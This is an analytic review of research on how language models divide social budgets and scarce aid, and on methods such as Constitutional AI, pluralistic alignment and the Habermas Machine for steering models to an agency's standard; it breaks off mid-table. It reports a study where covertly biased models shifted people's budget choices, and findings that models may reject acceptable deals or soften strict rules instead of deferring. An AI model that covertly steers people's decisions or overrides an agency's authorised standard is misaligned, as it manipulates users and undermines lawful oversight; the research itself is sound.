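In April 2026, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán had four models divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany for their paper *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026). The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok-4, and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The prompt told the model to act as a public policy expert, gave the size of the budget ($390 billion for Spain and $1.2 trillion for Germany), described the country's main problems and listed 12 areas of spending. Each model answered six times for each country, for 48 runs in total. The table compares the averages with rough shares of actual social spending in Europe.

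| Area | Average of the four models | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% in Spain, 14.1% in Germany | 40–45% |
| Health | about 18.6% | 25–30% |
| Employment | about 11.2% | 5–6% |
| Housing | 8.7% in Spain, 8.2% in Germany | 1–3% |
| Family and children | about 5.9% | 8–10% |

The models' allocations varied widely around the averages. Claude gave pensions 25.6 per cent of the Spanish budget and GPT-4o gave them 7.9 per cent, a difference of about $69 billion. Some models were also inconsistent. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7 to 24 per cent across six identical requests. Only Claude's priorities changed much between the countries, with pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany.

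The shortfall in pensions is smaller than it looks, because the 12 areas include education, justice and the environment, which the actual shares leave out. Within the five areas in the table, pensions receive about 26 per cent of the models' spending in Spain and about 49 per cent of European governments' spending, so the models gave pensions roughly half the usual share rather than a third.

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect public debate, where housing and unemployment attract more attention than pensions. Another possible explanation is the prompt, which described Spain's housing crisis, its youth unemployment of about 28 per cent, and housing shortages in German cities. A model that responded to the listed problems would put extra money there. But the prompt also mentioned ageing in both countries, and pensions still received little.

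The study's significance tests are unreliable. With 24 runs per country, the statistic comparing the four models cannot exceed 23, yet the reported value for justice in Spain is 49.5. The researchers seem to have counted the sub-categories within a run as separate observations, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The gap between Claude and GPT-4o on pensions is convincing without a test, since all six of Claude's Spanish runs fell between roughly 24 and 26 per cent.

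### Whether present spending is a fair yardstick

Calling 15 per cent an error assumes that Spain and Germany already divide their money correctly. The actual share results from ageing populations, past contributions and many elections, and does not measure how much anyone needs. In Britain, the state pension comes far closer to the Minimum Income Standard than out-of-work benefits do, so an adviser who applied that standard might well recommend a smaller share for pensions. A low share is therefore not a mistake in itself, though Spain and Germany may differ from Britain.

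However, workers have paid pension contributions for decades in return for a legal entitlement, and people who have already retired cannot save more. A share of 15.3 per cent would give Spanish pensioners about $60 billion, at least $96 billion less than a share of 40 per cent. A model that proposes 15.3 per cent without mentioning the commitments this would break has given bad advice, even if a country designing its system from scratch might reasonably choose the same figure.

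Comparing a model's division with actual spending is a fair way to test whether the model takes existing obligations into account, but a poor way to test whether the division is just. The shares also do not show which standard the model applied. A low share for pensions could reflect an assumption that pensioners already have enough, a judgment that housing does more for people's capabilities, or no definite standard. Telling these explanations apart requires an audit that varies one fact about the claimants at a time.

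### Equality against output

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, designed a simulation to make models choose between equality and output. They published it in October 2025 with results for 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model under test hands out mathematics and general knowledge questions, one at a time, to 12 recipients of varying ability. The researchers treat each question as an opportunity to work, so a recipient with more questions has more welfare. The score is

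score = (1 − Gini) × return on investment

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every recipient has received the same number of questions and approaches 1 when one recipient has received nearly all of them. The return is the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which rises with the length of the answers.

Suppose there are four recipients and 40 questions. If each recipient gets ten, the Gini coefficient is 0 and the score equals the return. If the best recipient gets all 40, the coefficient is 0.75 and the score is a quarter of the return. Giving the best recipient every question therefore improves the score only if it more than quadruples the return.

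The researchers also ran some simple rules for comparison.

| Who allocates | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the highest-scoring model | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| A lottery | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| A rule that picks whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| A rule that picks from those with the highest returns so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

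The lottery beat 15 of the 20 models, and the rule that picks whoever has had the fewest questions beat all of them. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are strongly utilitarian by default, putting total output ahead of equality.

Their figures show that the models' allocations were unequal, but not that the models were good at maximising output. The rule that follows returns achieved 122, and no model exceeded 70. GPT-5-High's return was only 14 per cent higher than that of the most equal rule, and its allocation was less than half as equal. Shi and colleagues found that several leading models relied on each recipient's initial rating even when later results contradicted it, which is closer to hiring on reputation than to utilitarianism. The models also worked from only the three most recent rounds, which may partly explain why rules that tracked every recipient's record did better.

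The simulation provides little evidence about welfare in the ordinary sense, because its recipients are language models. They don't benefit from an extra mathematics question, and going without one doesn't harm them. Sending questions to the program that answers them best is a sensible way to manage software, so a model that does this might still treat human claimants quite differently. The simulation also has no threshold of need. The Gini coefficient is 0 whether every recipient has one question or a hundred, so it cannot distinguish a community where everyone has enough from one where nobody does.

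### Equal outcomes that people find and models miss

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024, on ten small distribution problems with imaginary recipients. Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had given the same problems to human participants in 2007. Hosseini and Khanna gave each model each problem 100 times. In one problem, three people have to share three goods and 5 units of money, and numbers show how much each good is worth to each person.

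| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person B | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person C | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If A gets good 1, B gets good 2 and the money, and C gets good 3, each ends up with 45, for a total of 135. Giving goods 1 and 3 to C and good 2 to B raises the total to 140, but leaves A with at most the 5 units of money. Fifty-five per cent of people chose the equal division, which GPT-4o proposed in 8 per cent of its answers and Gemini in 2 per cent. Claude and Llama never proposed it. In another problem, 33 per cent of people chose the perfectly equal outcome. GPT-4o chose it in one answer out of 100, and the other three models never did.

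People chose outcomes whose only merit was perfect equality more often than any other type, but these outcomes made up just 12 per cent of their answers across the ten problems.

Once Hosseini and Khanna offered the models a list of possible divisions, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70 per cent of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still almost never did. The main obstacle for GPT-4o and Claude therefore seems to have been finding the equal division. Their explanations show that they gave each good in turn to whoever valued it most, and sometimes compared numbers wrongly. Newer models calculate far better, so this failure may have disappeared.

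"Equal" here means that each person is equally satisfied according to their own valuation. The researchers chose this standard, which is close to subjective wellbeing, before any model answered, so the problems cannot show whether a model would have looked at needs or capabilities instead.

A test with newer models suggests that better calculation does not bring them closer to people's judgements. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, September 2026) put models in the position of one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure and asked them the same questions that 150 people had answered. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the main comparison, gave the same answer as its human counterpart 61 per cent of the time, while Phi-4, a much smaller and older model from Microsoft, did so 67 per cent of the time.

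Most of the models were stricter than people. Han and colleagues compared reactions to shares that met a fairly modest guarantee, such as a quarter of the treasure's value or somewhat less. When only their own share was visible, people found 80 per cent of these shares acceptable, and GPT-5.6-Terra found 33 per cent acceptable. When everyone's shares were visible, the figures were 86 per cent for people and 19 per cent for the model. This strictness can do harm, because indivisible goods often cannot be shared out perfectly fairly, and a model that accepts only perfectly fair divisions may block a deal that everyone it represents would accept.

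Han and colleagues also analysed the written reasoning of three other models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models mostly compared it with a proportional share or with what others had. When asked whether to swap with another pirate, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division already gave nobody a reason for envy. The way a question is asked can therefore determine which standard a system uses, even if its designers never chose one. The experiment did not test need or merit, and it asked models to judge their own shares, whereas an official divides money among others.

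### Ranking homeless households

The most realistic of these tests used the records of people who had asked for help with homelessness in St Louis, Missouri. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had models rank 1,584 households from their answers to official questionnaires on topics such as health, past housing and where they usually slept. The records were confidential, so the researchers used only models they could run on their own computers. They chose Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, two small models that were already well behind the leading ones when the study appeared in August 2025.

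For each group of households, the researchers drew about 40 per cent of possible pairs and had the model choose which household in each pair should get transitional housing, a scarce form of longer-term support. They combined these choices into a complete ranking, then repeated the procedure. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The official score is the VI-SPDAT, a measure of vulnerability that more than a thousand North American communities have used. The last two columns have two figures because each model produced two rankings.

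| Group | Llama, first run and second | DeepSeek, first run and second | Llama and official score | DeepSeek and official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults (325) | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families (698) | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Young people (561) | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

Correlations with a second official score, which measures medical frailty, were between −0.03 and 0.16.

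The disagreement between runs is the more damaging result, because no view about who deserves priority can justify changing the order when the facts are the same. The choice of pairs varied, but this probably explains little of the difference, since each single adult was compared with about 130 others in a run, enough for a consistent model to produce nearly the same order twice. The reasons behind the rankings also changed between runs. Living in a car had opposite effects on a family's position in Llama's two rankings, slightly lowering it in one and raising it in the other, or the reverse if the scale is read the other way.

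The weak relation to the official scores is harder to interpret. Critics say the scores are biased against some groups and oversimplify complex needs. The scores also barely predicted which families and young people received intensive help. And the models were told to decide whom to prioritise, but not that the most vulnerable should come first.

### The most vulnerable or the best outcome

Two members of the team, Sanmay Das and Patrick Fowler, had already helped run an experiment, published in 2022, that shows how much that omission matters. In it, 458 people recruited online chose which of two homeless households should get transitional housing and which should go to an emergency shelter. In one part, participants saw only predictions of how likely each household was to need help again within two years.

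Suppose the first household has a high risk in a shelter and a medium risk in transitional housing, while the second has a medium risk in a shelter and a low risk in transitional housing. Someone who wants to help the most vulnerable would give the place in transitional housing to the first household, while someone who wants it to go to the household most likely to succeed there would choose the second.

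Among 179 participants who were not told which aim to pursue, 94 consistently favoured the better outcome and 67 consistently favoured the more vulnerable household. The other 18 followed neither principle. Thus 90 per cent of participants looked consistent, compared with typically about 40 per cent in simulations of people choosing at random. When participants saw household details without predictions, however, the two consistent groups made much the same choices. They may have needed the predictions to see which household fitted their principle.

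Pokharel and colleagues gave eight models ten pairs from this experiment. Most of the models were larger than the two in the ranking study. The pairs were already public, so the researchers could use commercial models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models saw only the household details, each one's choices were fairly stable across repeats of the same question but followed no single principle from one pair to the next. When they saw only the predictions, seven consistently favoured the better outcome, while GPT-3.5 favoured the more vulnerable household.

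Under American policy, homeless services should give priority to people at greatest risk. If an agency had supplied predictions but no standard, seven of these eight models would therefore have given advice that departed from the agency's rules wherever the two aims conflicted. How often they conflict depends on the detail of the predictions. In the St Louis data, the two aims favoured different households in only 1.5 per cent of cases with two households and three levels of risk, but in 63 per cent of cases with five households and exact probabilities.

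### Conflicting findings about the default

These results do not show that language models share one philosophy. Shi and colleagues describe a utilitarian default, but *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (August 2026) reports nearly the opposite. It tested 11 models on medical dilemmas that set principles such as fairness, patient benefit and avoiding harm against each other. All 11 put fairness first, and the form of fairness they chose most often was equal distribution of resources, ahead of distribution based on need.

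The form of the task may explain part of the conflict. A dilemma lets a model choose a recognisably equal option, as the lists in Hosseini and Khanna's study did for GPT-4o and Claude. In the simulation, inequality builds up over dozens of small decisions, none of which looks unfair by itself. Shi and colleagues found that limiting DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to one sentence lowered its equality score from 0.59 to 0.45, which also suggests that achieving equality takes some reasoning. But the studies also used different models, so confirming this explanation would require testing the same models on both tasks.

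Some models also consider how people came to be in difficulty, which none of the main currencies includes. In *FairFund-Bench* (July 2026), models divided money among requests for aid. Whether a person's hardship had structural causes or was self-inflicted made a median difference of $165. The difference grew to $381 when the prompt told models to consider who was most deserving, and it grew to $280 even under a prompt meant to represent need.

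That prompt defined need as "who would benefit most from receiving the funds". In rural Kenya, the households that gained most from cash were often not the most deprived, so this wording describes a different standard from need. An official who tells a model to allocate "by need" could get an allocation based on either standard, and has to specify which one they mean.

None of the budget, simulation, division and housing studies tested whether a model treats any level of income, health or housing as enough, so they cannot show whether a model is sufficientarian. They do show how models trade equality against totals, or one spending area against another. Their strongest evidence is that a model's allocations can change with the task, the wording or a simple repetition, even when the people affected stay the same.

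It is less clear how far this applies to current models. GPT-5.6-Terra's answers changed less with the question than people's did. It accepted 30 per cent of shares when asked whether they were acceptable and 26 per cent when the alternative was to swap, while people accepted 73 and 31 per cent. A more consistent model is easier to predict, but if its standard is wrong for an agency, it will apply that standard to every claimant.

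### How a model's leaning changes what people choose

A model's default matters less if officials ignore it, and *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do. The researchers asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Each participant proposed a division, discussed it with GPT-3.5-turbo and then made a final division. Hidden instructions made the model liberal for some participants, conservative for others and neutral for the rest.

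The largest changes came from people whose model leaned against their own party. The table gives the average change in each area's share of the money, in percentage points.

| Area | Democrats with a conservative model | Republicans with a liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The two largest changes in each column clearly differed from those among people who talked to the neutral model. The other differences were less certain. Participants exchanged about five messages with the model on average, and 48 per cent asked for its opinion on the budget. The liberal and conservative versions used similar persuasion techniques but stressed different things, such as the safety of citizens or a more equitable society.

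The experiment probably overstates the effect of an ordinary model, because the researchers deliberately made the bias strong. They also measured choices straight after the conversation, and the participants were not officials with a budget they knew well. But the model was weak by present standards, and an official who consults one every week would exchange far more than five messages with it.

Information can shift people's standards even when nobody tries to persuade them. In the St Louis experiment, a random draw determined which participants saw predictions of households' outcomes in the earlier tasks. Among participants who later followed a clear principle, 65 per cent of those who had seen predictions favoured the better outcome over the more vulnerable household, compared with 34 per cent of those who had seen none. The predictions contained no advice, but they drew attention to outcomes.

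There is some reason to doubt that a general warning about a model's leaning protects the people whose money is at stake. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, about 54 per cent of the participants who talked to a biased model recognised the bias, and their choices moved about as much as the choices of those who did not. This comparison is weak, because the groups were small and participants decided for themselves whether the model was biased. Also, no one told them which standard the model was applying or what another standard would recommend.

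## Training a model to apply a standard set by others

A model that leans one way still leans that way after officials are warned about it. An agency can instead use a model that developers have trained to apply the agency's own standard and to name that standard. Developers who want a model to serve people with conflicting views first have to decide how it should handle the conflict.

### Three aims for a model that serves people who disagree

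Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name refers to the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. A steerable model receives a perspective along with the question and gives an answer that faithfully reflects it. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

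Let x be the question, y an answer, a the specified perspective and G the population. The aims are then

- Overton: M(x) = W(x), where W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers
- steerable: M(x, a) = an answer that follows from a
- distributional: P(y | x) for the model = P(y | x) for G, for every answer y.

Suppose 60 per cent of the public think a hardship scheme should deduct disability costs from income, and 40 per cent think it should not.

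| Aim | What the model does when asked about deductions | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives the case for deducting all, some or none of the costs | Advice on what the rules should be |
| Steerable | Follows the regulation it receives, whichever way that goes | Welfare administration |
| Distributional | Favours deductions in six answers out of ten | Piloting surveys and estimating opinion |

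A benefits office needs a steerable model because its standard comes from outside the model and may change. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) also connects organisations' differing standards to the aim of steerability, and notes that ordinary training on people's preferences may build in one consensus view instead. But steerability does not guarantee deference, since a highly steerable model could adopt a caseworker's politics as easily as an act of Parliament. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt. A benefits office's model should be allowed to adopt only the authorised standard.

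A range of views is more useful to an adviser who asks whether the law should recognise disability costs. The main risk is false balance, where a model presents a fringe view as equally well supported. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. An adviser would also need to know how each answer would affect people like Ben, since a popular rule can still leave him without heating.

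### Why an office should not sample its threshold

A distributional model applies different thresholds in proportion to public support, which may seem democratic. Suppose 20 per cent of people would set the income threshold at £90 a week, 50 per cent at £100 and 30 per cent at £120. If the model selected a threshold afresh for each claimant, it would use the three thresholds in those proportions.

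If 1,000 claimants each had £110 a week and were alike in every other way, the model would accept about 300 and refuse about 700. The chance that it would treat any two of them differently is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 per cent. It could also refuse someone in greater need while accepting someone in less. It would refuse Ann, who has £95, 20 per cent of the time, so the chance that it would refuse her and accept a given claimant with £110 is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent.

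The model would match public opinion perfectly but treat claimants unequally, even though everyone in the survey wanted a single threshold for all. Drawing one threshold at random and applying it to everybody would restore equal treatment, but it would set the law by lottery. Using the median answer, £100, would give a stable rule, but the method would no longer be distributional, and a survey has no authority to set the rule anyway. Sorensen and colleagues themselves warn that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control.

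The method also requires choosing a population whose opinions the model will copy. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists global users, local communities, experts and marginalised groups as possible choices, and adds that existing inequalities shape those opinions.

A model can match the overall views of the chosen population perfectly and still be very wrong about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80 per cent prefer option A, and in the other 20 per cent do. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still correctly predicts 50 per cent support overall. If the groups were benefit claimants and everyone else, a minister who used the model to find out what claimants wanted would get the opposite answer.

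### Written instructions and principles

The simplest way to steer a model is to put the standard in its instructions. The agency writes down the currency, the threshold, the permitted deductions and the rule for comparing shortfalls, along with the law they come from and its date. The model receives this text with every case. When Parliament raises the limit, the agency edits one line without retraining the model. The method depends on earlier training that taught the model to follow such instructions closely, and where the text is vague, the model can fall back on its own defaults.

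Developers can also train a model on written principles. Anthropic published a method for this, Constitutional AI, in 2022:

1. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution.
2. The model drafts answers, criticises them in the light of the principles and revises them. Developers train it on the revised answers.
3. The model then produces pairs of answers to new prompts, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle.
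4. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles more easily than the unexplained choices of hired raters. That is an advantage, though a published list shows only what developers intended. *C3AI* (2025) describes earlier research in which a few general principles were enough to make an assistant relatively harmless, while specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour. A general principle such as "Be fair to people in poverty" would leave the currency, the threshold and every other disputed choice to a benefits model.

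### Examples and conditioned reward models

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the desired behaviour. The examples may be single good answers, which the model learns to make more likely, or pairs of answers with the better one labelled. The labels reflect somebody's standard for what makes an answer better. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that managers or clients often decide which values the annotators' labels should favour.

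A reward model can take the standard as an input. If r is the score and a the standard, the usual formula for the probability that answer A is better than answer B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A, a) − r(x, B, a)]))

Suppose a reward model is trained without the standard as an input. Sixty per cent of its labels come from offices that rank by income alone and put Ann first, and 40 per cent come from offices that deduct disability costs and put Ben first. The best fit then scores "Ann first" higher than "Ben first" by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A model trained only to maximise this score will put Ann first in every office, including those whose rules favour Ben. If the reward model also receives the standard, it can score each answer differently under each rule.

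A model can be given a standard as the text of a rule, a group's past answers, one person's written opinion or a profile of someone's values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tested value profiles in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They had questionnaire answers from 959 Americans, scored on 19 values such as security, achievement and caring for others, and used 152 contrasting profiles. A language model wrote 1,501 scenarios in which someone asks for advice and two values conflict.

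For each scenario, a classifier rated the relevance of every value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplied each rating by the value's importance to the person, measured relative to that person's average, and selected the two values with the highest products. Suppose someone scores 1.0 for security, 0.4 for caring and −0.5 for achievement, and the relevance ratings are 0.5, 1 and 1. The products are 0.5, 0.4 and −0.5, so the prompt includes an instruction to emphasise security and caring and give achievement less weight.

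Poole and Jahanbakhsh also fine-tuned a small set of extra weights for each value, using pairs of answers in which one expressed the value and the other did not. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The match is a rank correlation between the person's values and those expressed in the answer.

| What the model received | Match with the person's values | Quality of reasoning, 1 to 5 |
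|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The whole value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Only the values selected for the question | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| The selected values, plus fine-tuning | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic details barely helped, so an agency should give a model the standard itself rather than a description of the people who hold it. Selecting the relevant values worked better than supplying all of them, which suggests giving a model the regulation that governs a case instead of the whole benefits manual. Even the best match, 0.52, would be far too loose for deciding claims. AI judges produced these scores. When people rated the answers from 1 to 6, the selected values scored 4.62 with the targeted prompt and 4.44 without it, a small difference.

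The model was hardest to steer towards power, status, achievement and wealth. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect this is because these values conflict with its cautious, prosocial defaults. Similarly, a model advising on benefits might apply a generous rule faithfully but soften a strict one. That would be a failure to defer, even if one dislikes the strict rule.

For distributional training, the examples are whole sets of survey answers. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys. In one of them, 53.8 per cent of people called higher education spending a top priority, 34.0 per cent called it important but not a top priority, and the rest gave it a lower priority or opposed it. Training minimised

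−Σ P(y | x) × log Q(y | x)

where P is the share of people who gave each answer and Q is the model's probability for it. This sum is smallest when the two match. On questions the model had not seen, the average distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match.

Success on new topics depended on how closely they were related to the topics used in training. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* also became somewhat worse at creative writing. Jo used a very small model, so larger ones may be more stable, but an agency that fine-tunes a model on hardship payments cannot assume that the model will perform the same on other tasks.

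There is less work on training models to give the range of reasonable views. An earlier system combined a main model with several others that represented different communities, and needed a further model to summarise the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to give that range on its own.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules

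An agency that buys a commercial model also gets the developer's rules about whose instructions take priority. Anthropic sets out its rules in its constitution for Claude. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses the constitution to create training examples and rank responses.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should treat instructions from an operator, an organisation that builds a service on Claude, like those of a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow even unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. The paper's example is an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather, presumably to avoid seeming to predict delays. Claude should give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm increases, and should not follow instructions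 to act illegally or cause serious harm. By this standard, Claude should normally follow a benefits department's instruction to rank claimants by income with no deductions.

On contested values, the constitution's aim is for Claude to be seen as "fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum" (quoted by learntechmaury in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*). This is close to the Overton aim. Operators can change many of Claude's default behaviours within Anthropic's limits.

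Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they accept that rules make most sense when errors are serious enough for predictability to be critical. Welfare administration is such a case, since two offices should not reach different results because a model used its judgement differently. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it.

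OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which models follow OpenAI first, then the developer who builds the service, then the user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* justifies this by saying that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". An earlier version told models to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any part of the opinion spectrum. Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists both as user-level rules, which means that a user could set them aside.

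Both companies' rules therefore let an agency impose its standard. However, they rank people by their role in a commercial service, and neither gives a legislature its own rank. If a software supplier writes the instructions, the supplier is the operator, and its instructions take priority over those of a caseworker who quotes the statute. The claimant may not be in the conversation. Claude should consider the interests of such third parties, but it does not act on their behalf. To address this, the agency's contract with the supplier has to require that the instructions reproduce the law.

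Published rules also don't fully determine how a model behaves. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analyses 300,000 conversations and reports that the values Claude expresses vary with the model and the language. An agency that upgrades its model or serves claimants in two languages therefore cannot rely on the constitution alone to keep its decisions consistent.

### A redistribution rule trained on votes

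Researchers have also tried to draw a standard from the public and build it into a system. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to design a money-sharing rule that people would vote for.

Four players took part in an online investment game. In every round, one received 10 coins and the other three received an equal number each, from 2 to 10 depending on the version. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule divided it among the players. Suppose the player with 10 coins contributes 5, and three players with 2 coins contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three standard rules divide it like this:

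| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Equal shares let players benefit without contributing. Paying players according to how many coins they contribute preserves the initial inequality. Paying them according to effort favours the poorer players, but the richer player here puts in 5 coins and gets back 2.5, so may stop contributing.

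The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win these simulated players' votes, tested it on real people and repeated the process with the new data. In the final tests, players tried the AI's rule and a rival, then voted on which to use for further rounds with real money at stake. The AI's rule won 66.2 per cent of votes against equal shares, 60.8 per cent against payment by coins and 54.5 per cent against payment by effort. It also won 63.3 per cent against people the researchers had trained to divide the fund.

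The winning rule mostly rewarded effort relative to means, but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. Treating free riders this way is understandable in a game where everyone can contribute, but a benefits system that copied the rule would punish people who cannot work. The rule also had no threshold of need. At the highest level of inequality it won only 47.4 per cent against payment by effort, which was not a reliable difference.

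Koster and colleagues acknowledge that training on majority votes could sacrifice a minority's interests, although in their game the poorer players were the majority. They present the method as a way to find policies for elected representatives to consider, and say it does not support "AI government".

### Collective Constitutional AI

People can also choose a language model's principles by voting. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's proposals and on 21 examples from the researchers, casting 38,252 votes on the 275 statements left after moderation.

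An algorithm used the voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups. The researchers then ranked the statements by multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement. Suppose one group contains two-thirds of participants, and 95 per cent of it supports a statement that only 40 per cent of the other group supports. Overall support is 77 per cent, but the score is 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored about 0.72, so this one would be left out.

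*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right because the scoring method prevents a large group from outvoting the other. But the method protects only groups that the algorithm detects. If wheelchair users voted like everyone else on most statements, the algorithm would not treat them as a group, and the rest could outvote them on the few statements that mattered to them. The researchers also excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI. In a benefits system, that exclusion might leave out many of the claimants who find online services hardest to use.

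Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's constitution at the time, keeping everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's version emphasized impartiality and accessibility for disabled people more. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than the other model on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well in language and mathematics.

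The experiment showed that public input can change a model's behaviour. It did not measure how closely the model followed its principles, and it left the model to decide what to do when they conflicted. A distribution standard would have to settle such conflicts, because the choice between helping the poorest and helping the greatest number determines who gets paid. *C3AI* noted in 2025 that nobody had investigated how well a model trained this way follows each principle. Anthropic's 2026 constitution names its lead authors and credits colleagues, outside reviewers and several Claude models.

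### The Habermas Machine

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted on short statements but did not discuss them with each other. Several researchers from the redistribution project later worked on the Habermas Machine, a system that used AI to help groups find a shared position. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public deliberation.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) uses the American rules for allocating donated kidneys to explain the appeal. The 20-year process included repeated consultations with patients, doctors and advocates, and led to a widely praised formula with ten variables.

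The Habermas Machine works in these steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A personalised reward model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading drafts.
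5. Participants rank these and criticise the winner. The system uses their criticisms to produce a new set of drafts, and the group votes again.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system with 5,734 participants. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The system's first statements gave minority views roughly proportional weight, and its statements after the criticisms gave them more than proportional weight.

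How the system counts predicted votes is a distributive choice. Suppose five people would rate one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and would all rate another 6. Maximising the total or taking a majority vote selects the first, while protecting the least satisfied person selects the second. An earlier version of the system let researchers choose between such rules. If a group used the system to discuss whether to help the greatest number or the worst off, the designers' choice of rule would already favour one answer.

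*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection by the critic Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. This is a serious worry for a minimum standard. A statement that everyone should be able to "live with dignity" could win wide support because it leaves out how many pounds that takes.

Later work has tried to reduce the demands on participants, who still have to read, write and come back for each round. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would allow larger discussions, but a prediction of what a claimant would say is weaker evidence than the claimant's own words.

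### A training set in which the right answer changes

An agency that wants a model to follow whichever rule is in force could train it by showing it the same case many times under different standards. In the table's example, Ann has £95 a week, Ben has £110 but spends £30 of it on disability costs, and they are competing for one payment of £15.

| What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|
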